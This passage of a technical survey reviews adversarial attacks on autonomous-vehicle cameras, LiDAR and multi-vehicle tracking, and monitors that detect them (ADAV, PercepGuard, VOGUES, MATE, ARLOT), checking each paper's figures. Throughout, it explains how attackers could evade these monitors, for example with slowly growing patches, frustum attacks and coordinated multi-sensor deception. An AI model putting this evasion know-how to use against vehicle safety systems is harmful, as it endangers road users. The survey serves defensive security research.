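A persistence rule like this one reduces false alarms but delays detection. A monitor that flags 5 percent of clean frames raises 1.5 false alarms a second at 30 frames a second. If it must flag three frames in a row before raising an alarm, the chance of a false alarm falls to $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000, which is about one every 4.4 minutes.

The table also shows how the rule handles short attacks, assuming that the monitor flags 90 percent of attacked frames and that frames are independent.

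| Flags required in a row | Average time between false alarms | Two-frame attacks caught | Three-frame attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 seconds | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 13 seconds | 81% | 89% |
| 3 | 4.4 minutes | 0% | 73% |
| 4 | 89 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Hijacking a track takes only two or three attacked frames, so a three-frame rule either misses the attack or raises the alarm on the last attacked frame, when the track already has a false velocity. The alarm can still be useful, because at the recommended deletion age the false track lasts another two seconds, during which the vehicle could discard it.

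The 4.4-minute figure is much too high, because consecutive video frames look alike and a detector tends to repeat its mistakes. If the monitor still flags 5 percent of clean frames, but each flagged frame has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, a run of three or more flagged frames begins about every five seconds.

### Comparing frames half a second apart

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defence against patches that make a detector miss most or all of the objects in view. ADAV compares the detector's current output with its output half a second earlier. It works in two stages so that clean frames need little extra computation.

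In its first stage, ADAV calculates the mean squared difference between the detector's outputs for two frames, using all 25,200 candidate boxes that the detector (YOLOv5s) produces for each frame. If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV treats the frame being checked as attacked. The difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) when both frames were clean and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when one contained a patch.

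The second stage tries to remove the patch. ADAV calculates how much each pixel contributes to the difference and sums these contributions within 20-by-20-pixel squares. It paints a neutral colour over squares with unusually high totals, then runs the detector again. The repaired output joins a queue of reference outputs for later frames.

Mu tested ADAV on 100 clean dashcam videos and 100 copies with a moving digital patch, 133 minutes in all. The patch appeared between 1 and 10 seconds into each copy and varied in size, covering about a tenth of the image at full size. ADAV flagged 95 percent of attacked frames when the patch was larger than 80 percent of full size, and 52 percent when it was smaller.

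Mu doesn't give the false alarm rate, but the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that ADAV flagged about 19 percent of clean frames, which would be nearly six a second at 30 frames a second. Mu considers false alarms less important than missed attacks, because the second stage may find nothing suspicious and leave the image unchanged. The detection scores support this. In the table, local gradient smoothing is an older method that smooths areas of fine, high-contrast detail.

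| Defence | mAP, attacked | mAP, clean | Frames a second, attacked | Frames a second, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 | 63 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 | 35 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the attack and lost little accuracy on clean video. It ran at 56 frames a second on clean video, which implies that at most about 6 percent of clean frames reached the slower stage. That is hard to reconcile with a 19 percent false alarm rate. Under attack, ADAV ran at 20 frames a second, so it would have to skip a third of the frames from a camera that records 30 frames a second.

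### LiDAR detections against predicted motion

ADAV uses the previous output as its prediction for the current frame. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a monitor that instead predicts how objects will move. It checks for false objects that an attacker has added to a LiDAR point cloud.

The neural network MotionNet uses the 20 previous point clouds to predict an overhead map of the current scene, with each small cell labelled as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background. A separate detector finds objects in the current point cloud, and the monitor projects their boxes onto the map. If the most common label inside a box differs from the object's class, the monitor flags the object. A false car that has just appeared should cover mostly background cells, because it was absent from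 the point clouds used to predict the map.

You et al. used ten 20-second scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. They added a false object about 8 metres ahead of the vehicle in each of 362 frames, and ran the test with both the PointPillars and SECOND detectors.

| Object | False objects caught, PointPillars | False objects caught, SECOND | Map cells that agree with nearby genuine boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
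| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% | 85–86% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% | 56–58% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% | 1–3% |

The car results are good, but the 95 percent for cyclists is misleading. MotionNet labelled almost none of the cells under real nearby cyclists as bikes, so the monitor would flag most real cyclists too. You et al. attribute the poor results for small objects to MotionNet and suggest trying other ways to predict motion.

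The reported speed of 41 frames a second is for PointPillars and is calculated using network running times from other papers. With SECOND, which takes 50 milliseconds per frame, the same calculation gives about 18 frames a second.

Each attack lasted only one frame, so the test is less demanding than it looks. A tracker with a confirmation count of two or more would never have reported these false cars. The monitor would mainly benefit systems that respond to individual detections or need to detect attacks.

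### Motion against the claimed class

In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) detect misclassification attacks by classifying each object a second time, from its movement alone. Their monitor, PercepGuard, receives only the position, height and width of each tracked object's box in every frame.

PercepGuard uses a recurrent network, which updates a summary of earlier inputs with each new bounding box and predicts the object's class. Once the network has received enough boxes, PercepGuard raises an alarm whenever the predicted class differs from the detector's. For example, if the detector labels the car ahead as a person, the box's wide shape and steady position in the middle of the road still suggest a car.

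Accuracy levelled off after four or five frames. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but their recordings have only five frames a second, so five frames span 0.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, five frames would contain about a sixth as much motion, so the network might need more frames.

The false alarm rate on recorded driving was 5 percent of box sequences. The earlier figure of 1.5 false alarms a second doesn't apply here because this rate is not per frame. The rate could still be too high for a busy road. The Berkeley DeepDrive videos contain about two new objects per second, so a 5 percent rate would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds. When Man and colleagues trained the network on simulated driving and tested it on real video, the false alarm rate rose to 17 percent.

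The main attack used a digital patch to get a car classified as a person. The adaptive version also tried to change the box sequence so that PercepGuard would classify the sequence as a person's. The whole image was 416 pixels wide.

| Patch size (pixels) | Ordinary attack: caught | Adaptive attack: caught | Adaptive attack: overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
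| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

An adaptive attacker can make the bounding box tall and narrow while leaving it in the middle of the road. If the vehicle is stopped at a crossing, a real person could produce the same sequence. To distinguish the two cases, Man and colleagues gave the network the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed, since an object classified as a person that stays directly ahead of a vehicle travelling at 40 mph is almost certainly a car.

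With both speeds, PercepGuard caught 99.4 percent of adaptive attacks. Man and colleagues compare this with the 85.7 percent in the table, but some of the improvement may be due to easier data, because the new result comes from the CARLA simulator and covers three object classes instead of five. Their tests of attacks on several sensors are better evidence that the speeds help. Detection fell to 85.3 percent when the attacker also falsified the vehicle's own speed, only to 97.9 percent when the attacker falsified the LiDAR's relative speed instead, and to 72.7 percent when the attacker falsified both.

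Patch size also affects detection. When the attacker could alter more than half of the image, the version without speed data caught only 42 percent of attacks on recorded video.

In the physical tests, the team either displayed the attack on a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck or projected it from the following vehicle. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal pedestrian speed. Man and colleagues argue that a driver could intervene in time at such low speeds. PercepGuard also caught every adaptive attack, because the boxes were less stable than in simulation. But these attacks were equivalent to the smallest patch in the table, which had rarely succeeded in simulation either.

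### Tracks against visible parts

PercepGuard is much less suited to detecting track hijacking, because a car's hijacked track can still resemble the motion of a car. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an object's parts are where the tracker places the object. A separate network looks for wheels, bumpers and number plates on vehicles, and for heads, torsos and limbs on people.

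For each frame, VOGUES carries out the following steps.

1. It crops the image around each object and locates the visible parts.
2. It draws a box around each set of parts.
3. It pairs these boxes with the tracker's boxes of the same class, one to one, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5.
4. It raises an alarm if any box is left without a partner.
5. If all the boxes have partners, a recurrent network checks whether the parts have moved plausibly since earlier frames.

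If an attack moves a pedestrian's track to one side, the track contains no parts, and the real pedestrian's parts have no track. If an attack suppresses the track, the parts remain without a track. VOGUES can therefore detect a disappearance directly, whereas the covariance monitor for aerial video infers one from missed updates.

The digital tests used 197 driving videos and 19,562 still images of people. VOGUES detected every attack on the vehicles and 99.5 percent of those on people. The result was the same whether the attack shifted the track by 200 pixels, suppressed it, changed the class or deleted the detection, because none of these attacks affected the network that finds the parts. The still images test only the matching, since the recurrent network needs earlier frames and they have none.

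In physical tests with a projector, VOGUES caught all 32 attacks on pedestrians. It caught 30 of 33 attempts to hijack a vehicle's track and 33 of 36 attempts to change a vehicle's class. The missed attacks involved similar scenes, such as distant vehicles in the dark.

Muller and colleagues report false alarm rates of 1.78 percent for driving and 2.98 percent for surveillance. They also give an overall rate of 3.29 percent, which can't be an average of the two because it is higher than both. If the driving rate is per frame, video at 30 frames a second would produce about one false alarm every two seconds.

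On a laptop, VOGUES ran at 23 frames a second. Its stages take about 71 milliseconds in total, which would allow 14 frames a second if they ran one after another. The higher rate is possible if the stages overlap, but each result would arrive about two frames late.

An adaptive attacker has to move the parts as well as the track. Muller and colleagues found that this required an average of 22 percent more perturbation without the recurrent network and 50 percent more with it. In the paper's abstract, they report 30 times more, which doesn't match these measurements.

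Adaptive attacks on VOGUES always succeeded when Muller and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation. About 85 percent still succeeded when they restricted the perturbation to surfaces that a projector could reach in a simulated scene. All the adaptive attacks with a real projector failed because the projector was too weak.

Muller and colleagues reply that a successful attack would be conspicuous and expensive. The average pixel changed by 127 levels out of 255, and they estimate that a strong enough projector would cost $13,000 for use at night and $375,000 for use in daylight. The cost is a real obstacle, but the attack being conspicuous protects a vehicle only if someone is watching the road.

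### Several cameras and two frames

All of these monitors except ADAV and weighted average precision need a track or a motion prediction. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) works directly from images, because some newer driving systems turn sensor data into steering and braking commands without outputting any boxes. Its monitor takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views.

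A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module compares the left, centre and right views, and another compares the two moments. AD² uses these comparisons to label the current images as clean or as affected by one of three attacks: blur caused by sound, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or a digital perturbation that creates ghost objects.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on one simulated route and tested it on another. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. CyberDet, an older method for image classifiers, reached 98.1 percent accuracy, so a large part of the task may have been easy.

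AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that would be about two false alarms a minute.

Sahu and colleagues also tested AD² on the same three kinds of attack they had used to train it. When they tried a method that learned only from clean images, it separated the blurred images fairly well but couldn't distinguish the other two attacks from clean driving. AD² may therefore depend on having learned what particular attacks look like. They also assume that attackers don't know about the monitor. They argue that evading the monitor would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disrupt. This argument doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which are a digital attack.

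The driving tests show a weakness in persistence rules, since attacks on isolated frames can still do harm. Each drive's score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every frame lowered one system's score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring one frame in 11, or about two a second, still lowered it to 36. A second system with a built-in safety controller fell only from 74 to 70. The results are noisy. Each comes from a single route, and some attacks did more harm when they were less frequent.

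A monitor that requires three flagged frames in a row would never report an attack that alters only every eleventh frame. It could instead require any three flags within 33 frames. But if it wrongly flags 5 percent of clean frames, about 23 percent of clean 33-frame windows will meet that condition, even if the errors are independent.

### Attacks that stay consistent

A monitor that checks for sudden changes can't detect an attack that was present from the first frame. ADAV assumes the first half-second is clean. Mu suggests applying local gradient smoothing to those frames if they may have been attacked, but smoothing raised mAP only from 0.22 to 0.30 in Mu's tests, so the first reference could still be missing many objects.

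An attack can also begin gradually. ADAV squares the change in the detector's output, so a change spread evenly over ten half-second comparisons adds only a hundredth as much to each as a sudden change would add to one. By Mu's averages, that is about 0.2 per comparison instead of 21, which is too little to detect. This could happen without special effort by the attacker, because a patch on a road sign looks small at first and grows as the vehicle approaches. ADAV misses about half of the frames with smaller patches, and each missed frame becomes a "clean" reference for a later one. Mu replies that patches which change their pattern are still subject to the consistency check, but this doesn't address an attack that changes slowly enough to pass it.

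The LiDAR check has a similar gap. If an attacker keeps a false car in place for about a second, it will appear in all 20 point clouds that MotionNet uses, and the prediction may then include it. You et al. plan to test attacks that last several frames. They concede that 3D-TC2 would miss a real obstacle that an attacker hid from the start and kept hidden as the vehicle approached.

Plausible false motion is just as hard to detect. Man and colleagues expected PercepGuard to work against track hijacking, because it would be hard to produce a consistent false path with a patch fixed to a car, but they didn't test this. A year later, Muller and colleagues, including several of the same people, argued the opposite. A car whose track is hijacked may appear to change lanes, which is normal for a car, and a vehicle behind it might then accelerate and hit the real car.

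VOGUES handles this case better because the real car's parts stay where they are, but it tolerates small errors. Two boxes of equal size still have an IoU of 0.5 when one is displaced by a third of its width, or 0.63 m for a car 1.9 m wide. In the earlier five-frame attack with residuals of 0.2 m, the track passes that limit on the fifth frame. The alarm comes after the track has acquired its false velocity but before the two seconds of hiding, when most of the error builds up. Unlike a residual test, VOGUES can still find evidence during those two seconds because the car's parts remain visible.

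However, it can't detect invented objects. Muller and colleagues exclude such objects because a realistic image of a pedestrian has a head and limbs in the right places and could deceive a person too.

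## Experiments on combining several sensors or observers

A picture of a pedestrian can cause a false detection in a camera image, but LiDAR measures it as a flat surface. A second sensor, or a second vehicle with a different view, can therefore expose some attacks that checks on a single camera would miss. The amount of protection depends on the rule that combines the sources, because many rules do not limit how much one false source can change the combined result.

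### Weighted averages and medians

The standard rule weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If a camera and a LiDAR measure a car's position with variances of 1 and 0.25 square metres, their precisions are 1 and 4, so the LiDAR gets four-fifths of the weight. This works well on clean data, where the combined estimate has a variance of 0.2, lower than either sensor's alone.

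If an attack adds a 1 m error to the LiDAR measurement, the combined estimate moves 0.8 m, and a 10 m error would move it 8 m. A 1 m error in the camera measurement moves it only 0.2 m. An attacker who can choose a sensor will therefore prefer the LiDAR, which is the more accurate of the two.

Rejecting pairs of measurements that disagree only partly limits the damage. The difference between two unattacked measurements has a standard deviation of 1.12 m, so a test that wrongly rejects 1 percent of unattacked pairs must accept differences of up to 2.9 m. A LiDAR error of that size moves the estimate by 2.3 m. With only two sources, the test also can't show which one is wrong.

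With three sources, the system can take the median. If two uncompromised sensors put a car at 20.0 and 20.1 m and a compromised one puts it at 25 m, the average is 21.7 m but the median is 20.1 m. The median would be the same if the compromised sensor reported 100 m. An attacker does the most damage by always reporting a value far to one side, which makes the median equal to the higher (or lower) of the two uncompromised values. If each uncompromised sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the bias averages less than 0.06 m.

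The median is somewhat less accurate than the average on clean data. For three equally good sensors with Gaussian errors, its standard error is about 16 percent larger. The median also fails completely if two of the three sources are false and agree.

### Why LiDAR had the final say in Apollo

Before designing their clipping defence, Pan and colleagues tested whether fusing camera and LiDAR data protected Baidu's Apollo 7.0.0. They ran Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator and corrupted only the LiDAR detections.

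In the test, another car drove straight ahead alongside the Apollo vehicle. The attack shifted the car's three-dimensional box sideways in the sixth frame and hid it in the following frames. Apollo predicted that the car was moving towards it and made an emergency stop.

Apollo keeps a single list of tracks for both sensors, but several design choices give the LiDAR more influence than the camera:

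- A camera detection updates only the two-dimensional part of a track, so it can't directly correct a false velocity in three dimensions.
- Matching relies mainly on the three-dimensional boxes, which Apollo compares with existing tracks in seven ways, including shape and direction.
- A LiDAR match is enough to keep a track alive, but a camera match without a LiDAR match counts as a miss.
- The prediction and planning software relies more on the three-dimensional data.

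The rule on misses matters most while the LiDAR box is hidden, because Apollo then treats the car as missing and continues its track at the false velocity, even if the camera detects the car in every frame.

Pan and colleagues describe one scenario and give no success rate, so their test shows that fusion can fail in this way but not how often. They changed the LiDAR detector's output directly, and argue that an attacker with a laser could achieve the same effect. They also used a binary search to find the largest shift that Apollo would still match to the track, which is much easier in a simulator than on a road.

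They don't fault Apollo for preferring LiDAR, because LiDAR is usually more accurate and an attacker might deceive both sensors anyway. This seems too generous, because a camera measures direction well, even though it measures distance poorly. If a car 20 m ahead shifts sideways by 1 m, it moves 50 pixels in the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which is easy to notice. A filter can account for this by giving the camera's measurements a small variance across the line of sight and a large one along it. An attacker who wanted to fake a lane change would then have to deceive the camera as well.

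### Checking LiDAR against the camera

A monitor can also compare the LiDAR and the camera and raise an alarm when they conflict. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirrors that mislead LiDAR, proposes flagging any LiDAR object that has no counterpart in the camera image. The team also fitted a thermal camera to its test vehicle, because a phantom object gives off no heat.

Harmless objects also cause conflicts. The study's example is a reflective road sign that shows clearly in camera images but produces few LiDAR points. A monitor that treats every conflict as an attack would raise false alarms at such signs.

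Comparing detections in the image also leaves distance largely unchecked. Khan and colleagues describe "frustum attacks", which keep false LiDAR data consistent with what the camera detects. The frustum is the wedge of space behind one camera box, and anything inside it appears at the same place in the image. For example, if a LiDAR box moves straight back from 20 m to 28 m, its projection shrinks to 71 percent of its original width and height. Its IoU with the camera's box is still 0.51, so the pair passes a threshold of 0.5 despite an 8 m error.

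### How MATE estimates trust

Several vehicles or roadside sensors can share what they detect, which gives a system more sources to compare. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) present a multi-agent trust estimator (MATE) for road junctions, which estimates how much to trust each observer and each track. They assume that an attacker may control any observer, including one with valid security credentials, but not the central computer that combines the data.

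In each frame, the system carries out the following steps.

1. Each observer detects objects with its LiDAR and tracks them with its own Kalman filter. It also works out which areas it can see by following each laser ray to the point where something blocks it.
2. Each observer sends its position, tracks and visible area to the central computer, which matches these tracks to its own combined ones.
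3. The computer updates its trust in each combined track. An observer that reports the object counts in favour, and one that should see it but doesn't counts against. The observer's own trust determines how much its evidence counts.
4. The computer updates its trust in each observer. Reporting a trusted track raises it, while missing a trusted track or reporting a distrusted one lowers it.
5. When an observer's data updates a combined track, the computer multiplies the Kalman gain by the observer's trust, raised to an adjustable power. It flags tracks with low trust but keeps following them, so that they continue to count against the observers reporting them.

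MATE represents trust as a probability distribution between 0 and 1, described by two running totals. The total $\alpha$ is the evidence in favour and $\beta$ is the evidence against, so the average trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The update is

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \sum_i w_i c_i (1-v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is a piece of evidence between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), $c_i$ is the confidence in it, and $w_i$ is an extra weight for clearly negative evidence. Between frames, trust can also drift back towards its starting value or become less certain, since an attack may begin at any time.

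Suppose a new track starts with both totals, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, at 1. One observer with a trust of 0.5 reports the object, while three observers with a trust of 0.9 should see it but don't. Without extra weighting, $\alpha$ becomes 1.5 and $\beta$ becomes 3.7, so trust in the track falls from 0.5 to 0.29 in one frame.

Negative evidence gets extra weight because many accurate reports can otherwise mask a single false one. If an observer reports ten real objects with a trust of 0.95 each and one phantom with a trust of 0.05, the evidence averages 0.87. With a weight of 10 on the negative evidence, the average falls to 0.49. But an honest observer that reports ten real objects and misses an eleventh gets the same score, so the weight also makes the system less tolerant of ordinary errors.

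*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) focuses on these sparse attacks. It compares MATE with ROBOSAC and a new method, SABER, in 688 cases where one attacker among three to five observers hides or invents up to three objects.

### MATE's results for invented, hidden and shifted objects

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in three scenes from the CARLA simulator, each with four observers. They measured error with OSPA (optimal sub-pattern assignment), which combines position errors with a penalty for extra or missing objects.

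| Attack | Observers attacked | Result with MATE |
|---|---|---|
| Invented objects that stay in place | 1 of 4 | Removed 94% of the error added by the attack |
| Invented objects that wander randomly | 2 of 4 | Reduced the error by 76% on average |
| Two real objects hidden | 1 of 4 | Identified the attacked observer quickly |
| Shifted objects | None | No case study |

The results for invented objects are good, even with half the observers under attack. However, the objects invented by the two attacked observers wandered at random, so neither observer was likely to confirm the other's. Hallyburton and Pajic accept that coordinated attackers would be harder to detect.

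Hiding two objects from one observer had little effect on the combined picture, with or without MATE, because the other observers still saw them. This test shows that MATE can identify the attacker, but not that it improves tracking under such an attack.

Hallyburton and Pajic conclude that MATE also mitigates attacks that shift objects, but none of their case studies includes one. The scoring rule gives reason to doubt this conclusion because it counts any matched track as agreement. If an attacker shifts a car by less than the matching limit, the observer that reported the shifted track still gains trust. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, MATE accepts a match at an overlap of 0.3 as seen from above, so a car's box can move about a metre sideways and still match, as with an ordinary gate.

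The trust-weighted gain is meant to limit shifts like these, but it can do so only if the observer's trust falls. With a power of 1, a trust of 0.2 reduces a gain of 0.5 to 0.1, while a trust of 0.95 reduces it only to 0.475. Even if trust stayed high, ordinary averaging with the honest observers would pull the combined track back towards the car, so the final error would be smaller than the shift.

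The paper claims nearly 90 percent accuracy in detecting attacked observers, but this figure is the average trust assigned in the right direction, not the share of observers that MATE classified correctly. A score of 87 percent could mean that every honest observer had a trust of 0.87 and every attacked one had a trust of 0.13.

Other designs exclude suspect observers altogether. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026), four agents track a target with a particle filter that ignores measurements from compromised agents, and the two unaffected agents then find the target again. In *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), half the agents in a network are under attack, and an agent is flagged when its normalised residual exceeds a threshold. Exclusion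 stops even very large errors, but a residual threshold still misses an agent that introduces only small ones.

### Two vehicles under attack

MATE was tested only in simulation. *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* (Damanaki, Kapsali and colleagues, July 2025) used V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by two vehicles driving on real roads. Its tracker, ARLOT, tries to reduce the position errors of both vehicles' bounding boxes before tracking, and does not estimate trust.

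The attack moved individual LiDAR points by at most 20 or 25 cm, in directions chosen to make the detector fail. It displaced some bounding boxes, removed others and created false ones. With the 25 cm limit, the detector's mean average precision fell from 48.8 to 1.6 percent on one vehicle and from 46.9 to 5.0 percent on the other.

ARLOT pairs boxes that appear to show the same object, then connects all the boxes from both vehicles in a graph. For each coordinate, it finds new positions $q$ that minimise

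$$\|Lq-\delta\|^2+\|q-a\|^2$$

The matrix $L$ turns positions into each box's differences from all the others, and $\delta$ contains the reported differences. The first term therefore preserves the layout of the scene. The second term pulls boxes towards anchor positions $a$, which for paired boxes come from one of the two vehicles. ARLOT solves the problem twice, once with each vehicle's positions as anchors. It matches tracks to the first solution, then tries to match any remaining tracks to the second.

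The printed equations correct individual errors much less than one would expect. If $z$ contains the reported positions and $d = a - z$ contains their distances from the anchors, the solution for $N$ boxes is

$$q_i = z_i + \bar d + \frac{d_i-\bar d}{N^2+1}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of all the $d_i$. Suppose there are 20 boxes, and one box from the attacked vehicle is 1 m away from the other vehicle's version. The solution moves that box by only about 5 cm, and it moves the other 19 by about 5 cm as well. The method would correct an offset shared by all the boxes, but hardly an error in one of them.

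The table gives sAMOTA, a version of MOTA averaged over confidence thresholds and scaled so that 100 is perfect. V2V4Real's tracker and DMSTrack are existing methods that also combine data from both vehicles.

| Attack | First vehicle alone | V2V4Real tracker | DMSTrack | ARLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 80.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| 20 cm, first vehicle | 33.7 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 76.4 |
| 25 cm, first vehicle | 19.1 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
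| 20 cm, both vehicles | 33.7 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| 25 cm, both vehicles | 19.1 | 40.1 | 42.2 | 46.1 |

Most of the protection came from having a second vehicle. When the 25 cm attack hit only the first vehicle, adding the second vehicle's data raised the score from 19.1 to 68.3 with DMSTrack, and ARLOT added 2.2 points. When the same attack hit both vehicles, the second vehicle helped much less. With ARLOT, the share of objects tracked for more than 80 percent of their time in view fell from 80 percent without an attack to 19 percent.

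ARLOT's largest gain over DMSTrack in the table is 3.9 points, when both vehicles faced the stronger attack. The two-stage matching may account for much of this gain, since it tries a second time to match each track to a detection, but Damanaki and colleagues don't test the graph and the matching separately.

They also report an improvement of up to 23.3 percent, which compares ARLOT with the weaker of the two existing methods on a related score (14.7 against 11.9). The improvement over DMSTrack in the same test is 5 percent. That test included a simple defence of rotating each point cloud by 22.5 degrees before detection. With rotation, DMSTrack and ARLOT both had an sAMOTA of 48.2. The attacker did not account for the rotation, so an adaptive attack might remove its benefit.

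The scores are weak evidence about hijacking. Damanaki and colleagues count a track as correct if it overlaps the object by at least 0.25, so a track can be 1.1 m to the side of a car 1.9 m wide and still count. The attack was also untargeted and did not coordinate the errors on the two vehicles. An attack that moved both vehicles' boxes in the same direction would leave less disagreement between the boxes for any comparison method to use.

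### One misled drone in a pair

*Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, April 2025) reported 16 experiments with two small drones. Each drone used a camera and a neural detector to find a ground robot, then calculated its own position relative to the robot. The drones exchanged these positions by radio and tried to stay 0.9 m apart.

The team attacked only one drone, by editing its detections directly. In some runs, the edits made the detector appear to mistake the ground robot for an aeroplane, so the Kalman filter received no position. In others, the team added ten false boxes around the real one, each with a higher confidence than the real detection.

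The table shows how far the drones strayed from their intended spacing. The last column gives the filter's own uncertainty, measured by the size of its covariance and summed over 1,000 steps.

| Attack on one drone | Average spacing error | Filter's total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 m | 41 |
| 80% of detections lost | 0.10 m | 232 |
| 95% of detections lost | 0.62 m | 1,985 |
| False boxes, altered by 15% | 0.12 m | 40 |
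| False boxes, altered by 45% | 0.25 m | 46 |

Losing four-fifths of the detections did less harm than slightly altering the boxes. The filter's uncertainty rose sharply when detections were lost but barely changed when boxes were altered, even though the spacing error was then up to four times as large as normal. A monitor based on the covariance would therefore miss the altered boxes, as in the aerial tracker.

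Because the filter based $R$ on the detector's confidence, it gave the false boxes more weight. Under its formula, a rise in confidence from 0.80 to 0.88 lowers $R$ from 0.09 to 0.058, which raises the gain. In one run with boxes altered by 30 percent, the drone selected the wrong boxes after about 11 seconds, and its error displaced the formation.

The second drone didn't prevent this, because the drones used each other's positions to coordinate their flight, not to check detections. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani had earlier designed a module to detect compromised robots, but they left it out of these tests. The study therefore measures how an error spreads through a pair of drones when neither can check the other's data.

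The results for lost detections are also better than one could expect from a car tracker, because each drone received accurate velocity data throughout from a motion capture system that stood in for its onboard sensors. A vehicle cannot measure another car's velocity while that car is hidden from its sensors.

### Conditions these results depend on

Comparing observers works only where their views overlap. If one car reports a pedestrian behind a parked lorry and no other observer can see that spot, MATE has no evidence for or against the report. Yet warnings about hidden pedestrians are among the main reasons for sharing detections. An attacker could also falsify the area an observer claims to see, since the observer loses no trust for failing to report a car outside that area. Hallyburton and Pajic left this attack for future work.

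The observers also need to know their own positions and headings accurately. A one-degree error in a vehicle's heading shifts its estimate of the position of an object 50 m away by 0.9 m. An honest vehicle with a faulty compass could therefore look like an attacker. MATE assumes that the observers' positions and headings are correct and uncompromised.

Most of the trusted observers have to be honest. If two of four observers report a car and the other two report an empty road, two attackers may have invented the car, or two attackers may be hiding it. The reports are identical in both cases, so only prior information can tell the cases apart. For example, a city might start with more trust in its own roadside sensors than in passing cars. MATE allows this, but Hallyburton and Pajic didn't explore it in their experiments.

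Finally, the observers' errors have to be independent. When an attack makes each of two detectors miss an object in 30 percent of frames, both will miss it in 9 percent of frames if their failures are unrelated, but in up to 30 percent if the failures have the same cause. Damanaki and colleagues used the same type of detector on both vehicles. MATE's observers also all used one type, although roadside and vehicle sensors had different weights. An object that exploits a weakness of the shared detector type might therefore deceive every observer at once.

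### When one object fools several sensors

Sensors of different types can also fail together. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a 3D-printed object to escape detection by a camera and a LiDAR at the same time. They point out that fusion is more robust in principle only if an attacker can't attack all the sensors at once. Their attack also transferred between fusion methods, so switching methods might not stop it.

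Khan and colleagues' review also covers objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together. In a purely digital simulation, they combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR returns, which produced a phantom object with high confidence. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) likewise treats coordinated deception of camera and LiDAR as a single attack.

Agreement between the sensors then makes the harm worse. In the earlier example, the combined camera and LiDAR measurement has a variance of 0.2. If the filter's prediction has a variance of 1, the gain is 0.83. A 1 m error in the camera alone moves the track 0.17 m, but the same error in both sensors moves it 0.83 m. A test for disagreement doesn't detect this shared error, and taking the median of three sensors doesn't remove it if two of them are deceived. A different viewpoint might still expose the attack, and so might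 a sensor that the object wasn't designed to deceive, such as a thermal camera.

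## Physical trials and surveys of the evidence

Most of the attacks described so far altered recorded video, simulated sensor data or a detector's output. An attacker on a street has to put a real object in front of a moving camera and cannot control how the camera records it. Three studies published since 2024 tested physical attacks of this kind on trackers or the software that relies on them. Two also tested monitors, but only on recorded or simulated data.

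### Conditions that edited video leaves out

A printed adversarial patch loses detail in the image as it gets farther from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 50 cm wide spans 125 pixels at 4 m but only 25 at 20 m, so the finer parts of its pattern blur together. Turning the patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. Sunlight, shade and the printer's limited range of colours also change how it looks. In the APRICOT photographs, patches caused false detections about half as often as in digital tests.

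Timing is also harder, because a printed pattern can't change from frame to frame. A car at 30 km/h covers 3 metres in about 11 frames at 30 frames a second. A patch that works only over that distance has enough time for a hijack but far too little to hide an object for 60 frames.

A recording also doesn't change with the tracker's output. If a false detection makes a real vehicle brake, every later image changes, which may strengthen or end the attack.

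### Printed patches on pedestrians

In *PapMOT*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) printed patches on foam boards 50 cm across. When a person carried one, the detector produced a second, false box that overlapped the person's own, and the tracker sometimes assigned the person's identity to the wrong box. They designed the patches for one tracker, FairMOT, and tested them on another, ByteTrack, so the attack didn't depend on access to the target network.

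The physical trials covered three situations. The tracker assigned a new identity to a pedestrian walking alone within 30 frames. When someone with a patch walked in front of another person, the tracker gave the carrier two identities, and both people's boxes became less accurate. A patch standing by itself changed the identity of a pedestrian who passed behind it.

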